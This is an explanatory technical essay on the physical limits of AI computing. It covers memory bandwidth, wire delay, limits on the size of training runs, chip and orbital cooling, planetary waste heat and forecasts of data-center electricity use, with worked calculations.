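Dettmers writes that movement "scales quadratically with distance", without saying whether he means time or energy. The energy to charge a wire on a chip grows only in proportion to its length. The delay of a plain wire does grow with the square, since its resistance and its capacitance both increase with length L:

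> delay ∝ resistance × capacitance ∝ L × L = L²

Engineers avoid this quadratic growth in delay by putting repeaters along long wires. If they divide a wire into ten equal pieces, each piece has a hundredth of the original delay, so the total is a tenth of the original plus the delay of the repeaters. With repeaters at a fixed spacing, delay is proportional to distance. The same is true of optical fiber, where the energy per bit also changes little with distance inside a building.

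The geometry of memory also involves a square, but this one limits how far data must travel as capacity grows. On a flat chip, the area within a distance r grows as r², so a cache with 100 times the capacity has to extend only about ten times as far. Dettmers is right that larger memories are slower and that moving data farther takes more time and energy. But delay grows quadratically with distance only in wires without repeaters, so the quadratic rule is not a general law about moving data.

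### Fu's reply

Dan Fu accepts that hardware has constraints but argues that developers underuse their chips. In support, Together AI reports that training runs for models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often achieve about 20 percent utilization, and that inference often achieves less than 10 percent. Fu expects gains from designing software and hardware together and from training with 4-bit numbers. He also calls models a "lagging indicator", because companies trained the models of 2025 on older chips and had not yet used clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest ones.

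The training figure leaves room for at most a fivefold improvement. Doubling the speed by using numbers with fewer bits would bring the total to tenfold, about the order of magnitude that Fu claims. That would be a large gain, but developers could make it only once, so it would only postpone Dettmers's limit.

Low utilization in inference is weaker evidence of waste. In the example with 5-gigabyte caches, the chip can produce at most 1,600 tokens per second, which uses only 8 percent of its peak arithmetic. At that rate it is reading memory at full speed, so better software could raise utilization only by reducing the data the chip reads for each token. A chip running bad software could have the same FLOP-based utilization.

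The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026) brought the two researchers together. It named more varied hardware, smaller specialized models and alternatives to the classic transformer among the developments for that year. One of those alternatives, the state-space model, summarizes earlier text in a fixed-size memory, so its stored context does not grow with the conversation.

### The hardware predictions after one year

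Each GPU in Nvidia's 2026 Vera Rubin system has five times the peak 4-bit arithmetic speed and about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of a GPU in the GB200 system from two years earlier, according to the vLLM software project (2026). Its ridge point, the number of operations a program must perform per byte of data moved to reach peak speed, is therefore about twice as high, so memory bandwidth will limit more programs.

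Rubin was faster than the GB300, an improved version of the GB200, on all seven training tests NVIDIA (2026) lists. Per GPU, it was 1.4 times as fast for a recommendation system and for one language model, and twice as fast for DeepSeek-V3. With 1,024 GPUs, the DeepSeek test took 4.14 minutes instead of 8.03.

The gains in inference were much larger. In one test with the Chinese model Kimi K3, each user had to receive at least 50 tokens per second on average:

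| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Simultaneous queries | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second in total | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Power | 60 kilowatts | 101 kilowatts |
| Energy per token | 27 joules | 2.4 joules |

Koparkar (2026) reports in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that Nvidia's own measurements on coding agents show a gain of up to 30-fold per megawatt over the GB300. On another agent benchmark, vLLM measured 7.8 times the GB200's throughput per GPU.

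A modest increase in bandwidth can produce gains this large when each user needs a minimum speed. In the earlier example, the chip can give 12 users 50 tokens per second each. With 2.4 times the bandwidth and enough memory for their caches, it could serve 56, nearly five times as many. If each user needed 75 tokens per second, the number would rise from 1 to 31, because at that speed the older chip spends nearly all its time reading the weights and has little left to read users' caches. Figures like "up to 30x" therefore depend heavily on the required speed and do not mean that the chip is 30 times better.

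Dettmers's prediction that GPUs would no longer improve meaningfully looks wrong so far for inference, although part of the improvement came from faster HBM, which he had expected. The prediction is harder to judge for training because he was writing about performance per cost, and Nvidia's training results are per GPU. In the Kimi test, the listed power was about 3.2 kilowatts per GPU for Rubin and 1.25 for the GB300, so the training gain per watt could be much smaller than the gain per GPU. His predictions about racks and the end of scaling extend to the end of 2027, so neither can be settled before then.

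### How large a training run can be

HBM limits training less than inference, because the training text is available in advance and chips can process millions of tokens in one batch. The difficulty is spreading the work over enough GPUs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a three-month training run could get before this problem slowed or stopped it.

Companies can divide the work among GPUs by giving each one different parts of the text, parts of a weight matrix, layers, or experts (the separate blocks of weights in a sparse model). The GPUs then have to exchange results. A GPU working on matrices with sides of length d does about d³ multiplications but exchanges only about d² numbers, the same relation between volume and surface as in the surface law. Spreading the same job over eight times as many GPUs halves d, which doubles the amount of data exchanged per multiplication.

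With H100s, utilization starts to fall noticeably at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. A recent frontier run takes around 10^26 FLOP, and the one-gigawatt site in the earlier example could perform 9 × 10^27 in 100 days. A run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would need at least 2.5 million H100s for three months. Nvidia reported that Rubin kept more than 97 percent of its efficiency when a test grew from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, but that test was too small to provide much evidence about this limit.

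Latency, the delay before a result is available, sets an absolute limit in their model. Training has to finish one batch before starting the next, because each batch changes the weights. Within a batch, the data has to pass through the layers in order, forward and then back. Let L be the number of layers, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, and let τ be the shortest time for one multiplication and the communication that goes with it. Then:

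> run time ≥ number of batches × 4L × τ

A common rule for using computation well is to train on 20 tokens for each of a model's N weights. If a batch contains b tokens, there are 20N/b batches. Each weight takes about 6 FLOP per token, so the run takes 120N² FLOP in total. Therefore:

> N ≤ b × run time / (80 × L × τ)
>
> largest run = 120N² ∝ (b × run time / (L × τ))²

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use 4 million tokens per batch, 100 layers and 9 microseconds. With these values, the largest model that could be trained in three months would have about 4 × 10^14 weights and take 2 × 10^31 FLOP to train. Adding GPUs would not raise this limit. Doubling the length of the run or the batch size, or halving the number of layers, would quadruple the compute limit. Training a smaller model on more text, so that it needs less compute to run afterward, takes more batches and lowers the limit.

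These assumptions have an enormous effect on the point at which utilization starts to fall:

| Change from the H100 baseline | FLOP at which utilization falls |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^28 |
| A tenth of the latency | 10^29 |
| All GPUs linked as fast as those within a group of eight | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both hardware changes | 5 × 10^31 |
| Batch size grows faster with the size of the run | 3 × 10^33 |

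Batch size matters most, and its useful limit is statistical. Each batch gives an estimate of how to change the weights, and a larger batch makes the estimate less noisy. Beyond a critical size, additional tokens add mostly redundant information. The baseline assumes that this critical size grows as the 1/6 power of the run's total computation, while the last row of the table assumes a power of about 0.33, which DeepSeek reported.

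Later research suggests a value in between. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that the critical size grows as a power of the number of training tokens, and cites an earlier fit with an exponent of 0.47. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) confirms that the critical size depends strongly on the number of tokens and hardly at all on the size of the model. Under the 20-token rule, the number of tokens grows as the square root of computation, so an exponent of 0.47 for tokens is about 0.24 for computation. Using this exponent in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula would raise the latency limit about a hundredfold, to 2 × 10^33 FLOP. This is a long extrapolation, since the fit comes from a model with only 302 million weights.

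Developers can also change the batch size during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) finds that the critical size starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. A model with a billion weights reached a slightly better result in 43 percent fewer steps when training started with small batches and then enlarged them. Cutting steps by the same share in the largest runs would raise the latency limit about threefold.

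The speed of light limits how short the delay τ can be. Light travels 2.7 kilometers in the assumed 9 microseconds, or about 1.8 in optical fiber, so a cluster a few hundred meters across could have a much shorter delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think technology like today's could reduce it about tenfold at most. But money and power would probably run out before latency mattered. At 2024 rental prices, 10^30 FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, a three-month run of 2 × 10^31 FLOP would draw about 2,500 gigawatts.

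### Designs that avoid the memory bottleneck

The limit of 80 tokens per second for one user depends on several assumptions about how models and chips work, and engineers have found ways around each of them:

| Design assumption | Alternative | Gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight takes one byte | 4-bit weights | 2-fold | Some accuracy |
| Every token uses every weight | Sparse models | 18-fold for DeepSeek-V3 | More memory, larger batches |
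| Each pass produces one token | Guessing ahead | 2- to 3-fold | Wasted arithmetic |
| Memory bandwidth is fixed | Faster stacked memory | 2.4-fold from GB200 to Rubin | Price and heat |
| Weights stay outside the processor | Wafer-scale chips | 2,100 tokens per second for a 70-billion-weight model | Several wafers for one model |
| The chip can run any model | Weights fixed in silicon | 17,000 tokens per second for an 8-billion-weight model | The model cannot be replaced |

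DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, so a chip serving one user reads an eighteenth as much data as it would for a dense model of the same size. This advantage shrinks when the chip processes many users' tokens in a batch, because different tokens need different experts and the chip has to read most of the experts. A company needs about 18 times as many users to use each expert's weights as often as a dense model would. It also has to store all 671 billion weights, which is one reason to divide the model among many GPUs.

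Guessing ahead, or speculative decoding, uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. A small, fast model proposes the next few tokens, and the large one checks them all in a single pass, reading its weights once. It keeps the guesses up to the first mistake and corrects that one. If each of k guesses is right with probability p, the average number of tokens per pass is:

> (1 − p^(k+1)) / (1 − p)

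In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. With four guesses that are each right 80 percent of the time, each pass yields about 3.4 tokens on average. In 2023 Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias measured a two- to threefold speedup with no change in output quality. The method helps less when many users share the chip, because the arithmetic units then have less idle time.

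Stacked memory improves bandwidth by shortening wires and adding more of them. HBM sits beside the processor, so its connections must cross the processor's edge. Memory stacked directly on top could connect across the whole surface, so the number of connections would grow with the chip's area instead of its perimeter. Heat is the main obstacle, since the processor would have to be cooled through the memory or from below. Software can also shorten the distance data travels, as on Rubin, where vLLM divides the experts' weights so that each group of arithmetic units reads only from the nearest memory.

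Cerebras, an American chipmaker, makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer. Each wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory spread among its arithmetic units and a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second. In 2024 the company reported 2,100 tokens per second for one user of a Llama model with 70 billion 16-bit weights. Bandwidth alone would have allowed 150,000, so other delays limited the speed. The weights take up 140 gigabytes and need four wafers. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights would need 12, not counting memory for users' stored context.

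Taalas, a startup, builds the weights into the circuit, so the chip never fetches them from memory. In February 2026 it presented a chip that runs a Llama model with 8 billion weights at about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. A conventional chip that read one-byte weights at 8 terabytes per second could generate at most 1,000. Taalas rounded many of the weights to 3 bits to fit them on the chip, which made the model's answers somewhat worse. A customer who wants a different model also has to buy a different chip.

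## Heat removal from chips, data centers and the planet

A compact computer, like an animal, has to lose its heat through its surface, which grows more slowly than its volume. Cooling therefore limits how fast a dense machine can run.

### Why dense computers have to slow down

Suppose identical processors fill a cube with sides of length L. There are n of them per unit of volume, each gives off p watts, and each unit of surface can pass at most φ watts. Then:

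> n × L³ × p ≤ φ × 6L², so p ≤ 6φ / (nL)

Doubling the side of the cube halves the power that each processor can use. For example, let each processor take up one cubic centimeter and give off 600 watts at full speed, and let the surface pass 1,000 watts per square centimeter. If an operation takes the same energy at any speed:

| Side of cube | Processors | Speed of each | Total output, in full-speed processors |
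|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centimeters | 1,000 | 100 percent | 1,000 |
| 20 centimeters | 8,000 | 50 percent | 4,000 |
| 1 meter | 1,000,000 | 10 percent | 100,000 |

*Engines of Parsimony* (2020) gives the rule that a machine's power cannot exceed φ, the maximum power per unit area, times the area of a convex surface around the machine. The total speed of N processors therefore grows as N^(2/3), the same exponent as in the surface law for animals' metabolic rates. The surface law also requires φ to be the same in animals of every size, which measurements contradict. For computers, φ depends on the cooling technology, which engineers can change. A reversible computer would do somewhat better, because it releases less heat per operation when it runs slowly. *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) finds that its total speed could grow as the 5/2 power of its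 radius, which is faster than its surface area grows but slower than its volume.

A truly solid block would do much worse than the table suggests, because heat from the middle has to pass through the rest of the block. For a given power per unit volume, the temperature difference between center and surface grows with the square of the block's size. A ball of silicon 10 centimeters across, with its center 100°C hotter than its surface, could get rid of only about 36 watts per cubic centimeter.

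Internal coolant channels remove this obstacle. Water that flows at one meter per second and warms by 40°C carries away about 17 kilowatts per square centimeter of pipe opening. But the water must still enter and leave through the outside of the block. If the length of the block's sides doubles, it produces eight times the heat but has only four times the surface, so the water must flow twice as fast or the pipes must take up twice the share of the surface. Channels therefore raise φ greatly but leave the exponent at 2/3.

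A data center avoids the problem by spreading its machines over the ground and supplying each rack with its own coolant, so cooling capacity grows in proportion to the number of machines. However, signals take longer to cross a wide building than a compact cube. Geometry limits how much computing fits in a small space, and so how quickly its parts can communicate, but not the total amount of computing.

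### The end of Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out how to shrink transistors without making chips hotter. Let s be the factor by which every length shrinks, and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance falls as s, each transistor can switch 1/s times as often, and 1/s² times as many fit on the same area:

> energy per switch ∝ capacitance × voltage² ∝ s³
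>
> heat per unit of area ∝ s³ × 1/s × 1/s² = 1

Dennard scaling, which lowers voltage in proportion to transistor size, made chips faster without increasing the heat from each square centimeter. If the voltage stays constant, halving the transistor's size only halves the energy per switch. Four times as many transistors then fit in the same area, and if each switches twice as often, the heat from each square centimeter quadruples.

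Chipmakers followed the rule only in part. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues collected data on 790 processors in *CPU DB*. Between Intel's 80386 (1985) and the Pentium 4, features shrank 16-fold but voltage fell only about fourfold. Clock speed rose 200-fold, far more than transistor speed, because designers divided the work into shorter steps. These changes should have raised heat per unit area about 200-fold. Better circuits, including ones that switch off idle parts, held the increase to a little over 32-fold by 2005.

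In February 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's architecture chief, warned chip designers that this could not go on. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reported his projection that chips would be as hot as nuclear reactors by 2010 and as hot as the Sun's surface by 2015. The comparison is of watts per square centimeter, not temperature. A chip can match a glowing filament's power density and stay below 100°C if water carries the heat away.

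Gelsinger's projection was conditional. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, assumed that transistor counts and clock speeds would both keep doubling every two years while voltage hardly fell. He concluded that such chips would need too much power to be practical, and he recommended putting several processors on one chip. Yet he ended the same paper by predicting clock speeds of 20 to 30 gigahertz for 2010. A graphics chip of the time, AMD's Radeon HD 5870 from 2009, makes a useful comparison:

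| | Gelsinger's prediction for 2010 | Radeon HD 5870 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1 billion | 2.15 billion |
| Clock speed | 20 to 30 gigahertz | 0.85 gigahertz |
| Operations per second | 1 trillion | 2.7 trillion |

Gelsinger had general-purpose processors in mind, and a graphics chip reaches its peak performance only on highly parallel work. The clock speeds of general-purpose processors had stalled at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

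From the 130-nanometer generation on, supply voltage fell slowly if at all, because of leakage. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explain in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that a transistor needs a certain threshold voltage to stay off, and that leakage current grows exponentially as engineers lower that threshold. The scale of this effect is kT/q, where q is the electron's charge, and it does not shrink with the transistor. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by about 60 millivolts increases the leakage about tenfold. Dennard had pointed out this exception to scaling in 1974.

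Parallel designs kept computation growing because slower circuits can run at lower voltage. If a circuit running at half speed needs 30 percent less voltage, each operation takes about half the energy. Two such circuits can then do the work of one full-speed circuit on about half the power, but they take up twice the area, and the program must have enough independent work for both.

The ceiling on clock speed has held for two decades. Nvidia's H100 runs at under 2 gigahertz, about the same as the fastest Pentium 4 of 2001. The H100 performs roughly 100,000 times as many operations per second, although on numbers with fewer bits.

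### How tightly switches can be packed

Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, asked how much heat the smallest and fastest possible switches would produce. They started from the Landauer energy, E = kT ln 2, and used Heisenberg's uncertainty relations to estimate a size and a speed for an electron of mass m:

> smallest width = ħ / √(2mE) ≈ 1.5 nanometers
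>
> shortest switching time = ħ / E ≈ 0.04 picoseconds

About 4 × 10^13 such switches would fit on a square centimeter. If they all switched as fast as possible, they would give off between 3 and 4 megawatts. Electrons tunnel through barriers this thin, so the barriers have to be higher, and the full model gives 5 to 10 megawatts per square centimeter. The Sun's surface emits about 6,000 watts per square centimeter.

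No known method could cool such a chip. Experimenters had removed 790 watts per square centimeter with water in microscopic channels cut into silicon. Zhirnov and colleagues cited an estimate that flowing coolant could remove at most about 1,000 watts per square centimeter, and they considered several hundred achievable in practice. Refrigerating the chip below room temperature would not help, because the refrigerator would use more energy than the switches saved.

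Designers would therefore have to trade density against speed. If q is the heat that the cooling can remove per unit of area:

> switches per unit of area × switching rate ≤ q / E

That still leaves a lot of room for improvement. With q at 1,000 watts and E at kT ln 2, a fully packed square centimeter could switch at about 8 gigahertz. If each switching operation used 1 electronvolt, the rate would fall to about 0.14 gigahertz. The H100 has about 10^10 transistors per square centimeter, about 1/4,000 as many as the fully packed chip.

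In *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata*, Lent, Liu and Lu (2006) disputed both halves of the calculation. The minimum width comes from a formula for a freely moving electron, which does not apply to one held between barriers. Chemists had already made molecules that could store a bit as charge in sites about 0.6 nanometers apart. Lent and colleagues also objected that, as in reversible computing, a switch does not have to turn its barrier energy into heat.

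In their simulations, logic cells that undid their intermediate results released much less than kT ln 2 per cycle. Working prototypes existed only at very low temperatures. Heat still matters despite the dispute. In an example from Lent and colleagues, devices one nanometer square that ran at 100 gigahertz and wasted just 0.1 electronvolts per cycle would produce 160 kilowatts per square centimeter. The figure of 5 to 10 megawatts thus applies to charge-based switches that waste all their energy and run at top speed, and the limit on packing depends on both how much energy the switches waste and how fast they run.

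### Cooling AI chips

An H100 gives off up to 700 watts from about 8 square centimeters of silicon, or 86 watts per square centimeter. In 2001 the chip industry's roadmap projected 93 watts per square centimeter for 2016 and, according to Zhirnov and colleagues, listed it among the problems with no known solution. Manufacturers now cool chips like this routinely. An H100's average heat output per unit of area is about a ninth of what the microchannel experiment removed, although some spots on a chip run much hotter.

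Total heat has grown faster than heat per square centimeter because manufacturers join several pieces of silicon in one package and put more packages in each rack. A single modern GPU can draw over 1,000 watts, according to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*.

Fans and metal fins can still cool an H100. Denser systems use cold plates, which are metal blocks that sit directly on the chips and carry water through fine channels. Nvidia's racks of 72 GB200 GPUs give off around 120 kilowatts of heat. Removing this heat takes about 3 liters of water per second if the water warms by 10°C. Air that warms by 15°C would have to flow through the single cabinet at nearly 7 cubic meters per second.

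The water must then release its heat outdoors. Evaporation is effective, but using it alone to remove one gigawatt would take about 36 million liters of water a day. Dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator, use almost no water but need more fans and land. They work best if the chips tolerate warm coolant, since water at 45°C can lose heat to outdoor air almost anywhere without refrigeration. These constraints are matters of cost, local water supply and site design, and a company with enough land can install more of the same cooling equipment for every additional rack.

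### Radiators in orbit

Several companies plan to avoid limits on land and power by computing in space. Starcloud has already launched a satellite carrying an H100 (Pan, *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges*, 2026). SpaceX revealed a 150-kilowatt design called AI1 in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). On December 1, Nvidia and SpaceX announced Kyber Galaxy, an enclosure for 72 Rubin GPUs. Nvidia is aiming for a third of the mass and volume of the equivalent rack on the ground, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026).

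People disagree about whether such machines can stay cool. nanoscale views' *Data centers in space make no sense to me* (2026), by a physics blogger, stresses that a vacuum is an excellent thermal insulator, and Pan calls cooling perhaps the industry's biggest obstacle. Longest Path Search's *Cooling in space* (2026) considers it "definitely doable". The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface of area A can radiate at absolute temperature T:

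> P = σAT⁴, with σ = 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square meter per kelvin⁴

At 300 K (27°C), a perfect radiator emits 459 watts per square meter from each face. A panel that radiates from both faces emits 919 watts per square meter, so one gigawatt of heat needs about 1.1 square kilometers of panel. At 350 K (77°C), each face emits 851 watts per square meter, and the required panel area falls to about 0.6 square kilometers.

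Real radiators emit less heat than ideal ones, and they absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) allows for imperfect emission and estimates that a radiator at 350 K needs about 1,500 square meters of radiating surface per megawatt. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) also subtracts 150 watts per square meter of absorbed heat, which leaves about 500 watts per square meter. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes mounting solar cells and chips on a panel whose back is a cool, one-sided radiator for both.

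| Assumptions | Watts per square meter of surface | Surface for 1 gigawatt of heat |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect radiator, 300 K | 459 | 2.2 square kilometers |
| Perfect radiator, 350 K | 851 | 1.2 square kilometers |
| Imperfect emission, 350 K | about 670 | 1.5 square kilometers |
| Imperfect emission and absorbed heat, 350 K | about 500 | 2.0 square kilometers |
| Back of a solar panel, 20 to 30°C | 370 | 2.7 square kilometers |

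Two-sided panels need half the listed area. Solar cells that convert 30 percent of the sunlight would need about 2.4 square kilometers to supply the gigawatt. Anyone who can build that array can probably also build a large enough radiator, and physics does not rule out cooling in orbit.

Data centers in space would also need large, heavy radiators, so cooling there is not free. The main cooling system of the International Space Station can shed about 70 kilowatts, so shedding a gigawatt would take about 14,000 such systems. At the 5 kilograms per square meter assumed in the study of megawatt-class centers, the radiators for one gigawatt of heat would weigh 10,000 tonnes and take a hundred launches of 100 tonnes each. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a 5-kilogram radiator that sheds about 2 kilowatts, which would lower the total to 2,500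 tonnes per gigawatt, but the design is preliminary.

Hotter radiators would save a lot of weight, since raising their temperature from 350 K to 385 K cuts the area by a factor of 1.46. But the chips have to be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow to it, and silicon circuits stop working reliably at around 400 K.

Small satellites are easier to cool because their heat travels a shorter distance. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that an existing 40-kilowatt Starlink satellite needs about 19 square meters of two-sided radiator at 370 K. This estimate ignores imperfect emission, absorbed heat and the difficulty of carrying heat to the panel. The paper also finds that cooling without pumps "looks plausible" up to 100 kilowatts. At that size, a gigawatt would take 10,000 satellites, and a program running on many of them would have to send data between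 satellites instead of between racks.

Larger satellites need pumped cooling, which can fail. According to the study of megawatt-class centers, a 25-kilogram module producing 5 kilowatts of heat would warm by 0.4°C per second after losing its cooling. It would use up a 25°C safety margin in about a minute, so the hardware would have to throttle itself without waiting for commands from the ground.

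### Waste heat and the planet

The Earth can also lose heat only by radiating it into space. It absorbs sunlight and warms until it radiates as much as it absorbs. Fossil and nuclear power add heat by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* points out that solar and wind power mostly redirect energy the planet would have received anyway, although dark solar panels absorb more sunlight than the pale ground under them.

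Its sequel puts a date on the danger. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, propose AI's heat as a tenth "planetary boundary", in addition to nine environmental limits that other scientists had suggested, and give civilization 6.5 years before it crosses a critical threshold. They take the Earth's energy imbalance, the rate at which it absorbs more heat than it emits, as 1.36 watts per square meter. Over the whole surface for a year, that comes to 2.19 × 10^22 joules. They then divide the heat needed for another 0.3°C of warming by this rate:

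> 0.3°C × 4.76 × 10^23 joules per °C ≈ 1.42 × 10^23 joules
>
> 1.42 × 10^23 joules / 2.19 × 10^22 joules per year ≈ 6.5 years

The imbalance has been measured, and by conservation of energy the extra heat must go somewhere. Calculating surface warming from it takes more assumptions, because much of the heat sinks into the deep ocean. Zhu and Zhu's figures imply warming of about 0.46°C per decade, well above the 0.2 to 0.3°C measured recently. The 1.5°C threshold is a goal from the Paris climate agreement. Climate damage increases with warming, but no law of physics implies ecological collapse at 1.5°C.

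The 6.5-year figure does not include AI's heat. Zhu and Zhu describe it as an upper bound for a world without AI's involvement and call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". Greenhouse gases cause most of Earth's energy imbalance. All the energy that humanity uses, about 6.3 × 10^20 joules a year, equals only 3 percent of that imbalance, and the roughly 1.6 × 10^18 joules that data centers use each year equal less than a hundredth of a percent. The carbon dioxide from a gas-fired power plant eventually warms the planet far more than the plant's own heat does.

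The paper mentions AI only when it suggests that runaway growth could cut the remaining time to 4 or 5 years. It calls this growth "super-exponential" but gives no rate. To use up the remaining heat in 5 years, AI would have to release an average of 6.5 × 10^21 joules a year, starting now, which is ten times humanity's present energy use. For 4 years, it would have to release more than twenty times present use, and no trend in chips or power plants comes close to either figure.

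Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, do state a growth rate. They calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, which they call the Kelvin Limit. If D is the present use of energy and P the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, energy use growing at a rate r reaches this limit after:

> t = (1/r) × ln[(P/D) × ((373/255)⁴ − 1)] ≈ 10/r

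Here 255 K is the temperature at which the Earth would radiate as much as it absorbs if it had no greenhouse effect. Using the actual average surface temperature, about 288 K, would reduce the 10 to 9.3, so the choice of temperature hardly affects the result. The growth rate matters far more. The limit is 67 years away at 15 percent growth a year, and about 470 years away at 2.14 percent, the average growth rate of world energy use since 1964.

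The 15 percent is the recent growth rate of data centers' electricity use, but Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to the world's total energy use. If only data centers grew at that rate, and ran entirely on fossil or nuclear power, they would take about 106 years to reach the limit. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, points out that people would be in trouble long before the oceans boiled. After about 63 years, the data centers' heat would equal Earth's current energy imbalance. But nobody has a reason to expect 63 years of steady 15 percent growth. Nachtrieb and Smith list higher electricity prices and more efficient hardware among the things that could slow it.

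Choosing an acceptable amount of heat gives a more useful ceiling. If the world allowed data centers to add an average of 0.1 watts of heat per square meter of the Earth's surface, the usual estimates of climate sensitivity imply that the planet would eventually warm by a little under 0.1°C. The total would be 51,000 gigawatts, about 1,000 times what data centers use today. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, data centers could then perform about 4 × 10^32 FLOP in 100 days. Running on sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, or moving the computers into orbit, would raise that figure.

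## Electricity supply and forecasts of AI's energy use

Long before waste heat becomes a limit for the planet, the owners of data centers have to find the electricity. How much computation it buys follows from the same identity as for the one-gigawatt site:

> operations = power × time × FLOP per joule

Electricity supply firmly limits AI computation over a single year, because new power plants and transmission lines take longer than that to build, and engineers have already designed the chips that companies will install. The limit loosens over decades because both power and efficiency can grow. If efficiency keeps rising by 40 percent a year, in ten years chips will perform 29 times as many operations per joule. If power also doubles every five years, total computation will rise more than a hundredfold over the same decade.

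### Forecasts that left out efficiency

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8 percent of US electricity, and that the digital economy would use half of it within about a decade. They concluded that the country would need more coal. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the inputs and found the 8 percent figure about eight times too high. For example, Mills had assumed 1,000 watts for a personal computer and its accessories, while a typical computer and monitor drew about 150.

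Lovins (2025), an energy analyst, attributes a similar forecast for 2020 to the US coal industry and calls such claims "spectacularly wrong but widely believed". US data centers used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. Including personal computers and phones would raise that share, but it would still be far below half.

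In 2015 two US industry bodies, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, warned that by about 2040 computing would need more energy than the world produces. They multiplied a rising number of bit operations by a constant 10^-14 joules each, roughly what computers used at the time. The warning was conditional, since they were making a case for research, and they also plotted energy use for a target of 10^-17 joules per operation. If computation doubles every 18 months, that thousandfold gain in efficiency would postpone the shortfall by 15 years.

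The world now uses about 360 times as much energy as its data centers do. For data centers to use that much by 2040, their energy use would have to grow 48 percent a year. Current projections to 2030 imply growth of about 16 percent a year.

Eric Masanet and colleagues, including Koomey, estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the computing work of the world's data centers rose about 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their energy use rose only 6 percent, to 205 terawatt-hours (205 billion kilowatt-hours). At 2010 efficiency, the computing done in 2018 would have taken about 1,250 terawatt-hours. Efficiency rose because processors improved, software ran several customers' jobs on one server so that fewer servers stood idle, and companies moved from small server rooms to large data centers that needed less power for cooling.

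Some of these gains can happen only once. A site that uses 10 percent extra power for cooling can never save more than that 10 percent by improving its cooling. Energy use also stayed flat only because work grew by about 26 percent a year while efficiency grew by about 25 percent, and no law connects the two rates.

### How AI ended the flat period

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. That is about 2.4 times Masanet's figure for 2018, although the methods differ. Consumption rose by 17 percent in 2025, and by 50 percent in AI-focused data centers.

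Efficiency kept improving, but computation grew faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the chips' efficiency rises 1.4-fold a year, the electrical power that each year's new chips draw grows about 1.8-fold a year.

The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen even faster, by at least a factor of ten a year according to the IEA, because software has improved as well as hardware. Answering all the world's conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of the electricity data centers use. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, writes that today's data centers have enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read.

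As AI has become more efficient, people have moved to uses that need more energy. Video generation, step-by-step reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI data centers used 50 percent more electricity, they did about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of the same difficulty. A forecaster who included the efficiency gain but missed the new uses would have predicted a steep fall in energy use.

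Lovins warned in May 2025 that companies and utilities might spend $100 billion or more on data centers and power plants that nobody would need, because efficiency was roughly quadrupling each year and demand was uncertain. Demand has held up so far. The IEA reports that the number of active users of major AI models tripled in a year and that developers' revenue rose fivefold.

### The IEA's projection for 2030

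In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centers would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity. Its November outlook raised this to about 1,000, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. The higher figure comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), so it depends on what governments have said they will do. At that level, data centers' average power use would rise from 55 gigawatts in 2025 to 114 in 2030. Their share of world electricity use in 2025 was 1.7 percent, based on the total of 28,600 terawatt-hours given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

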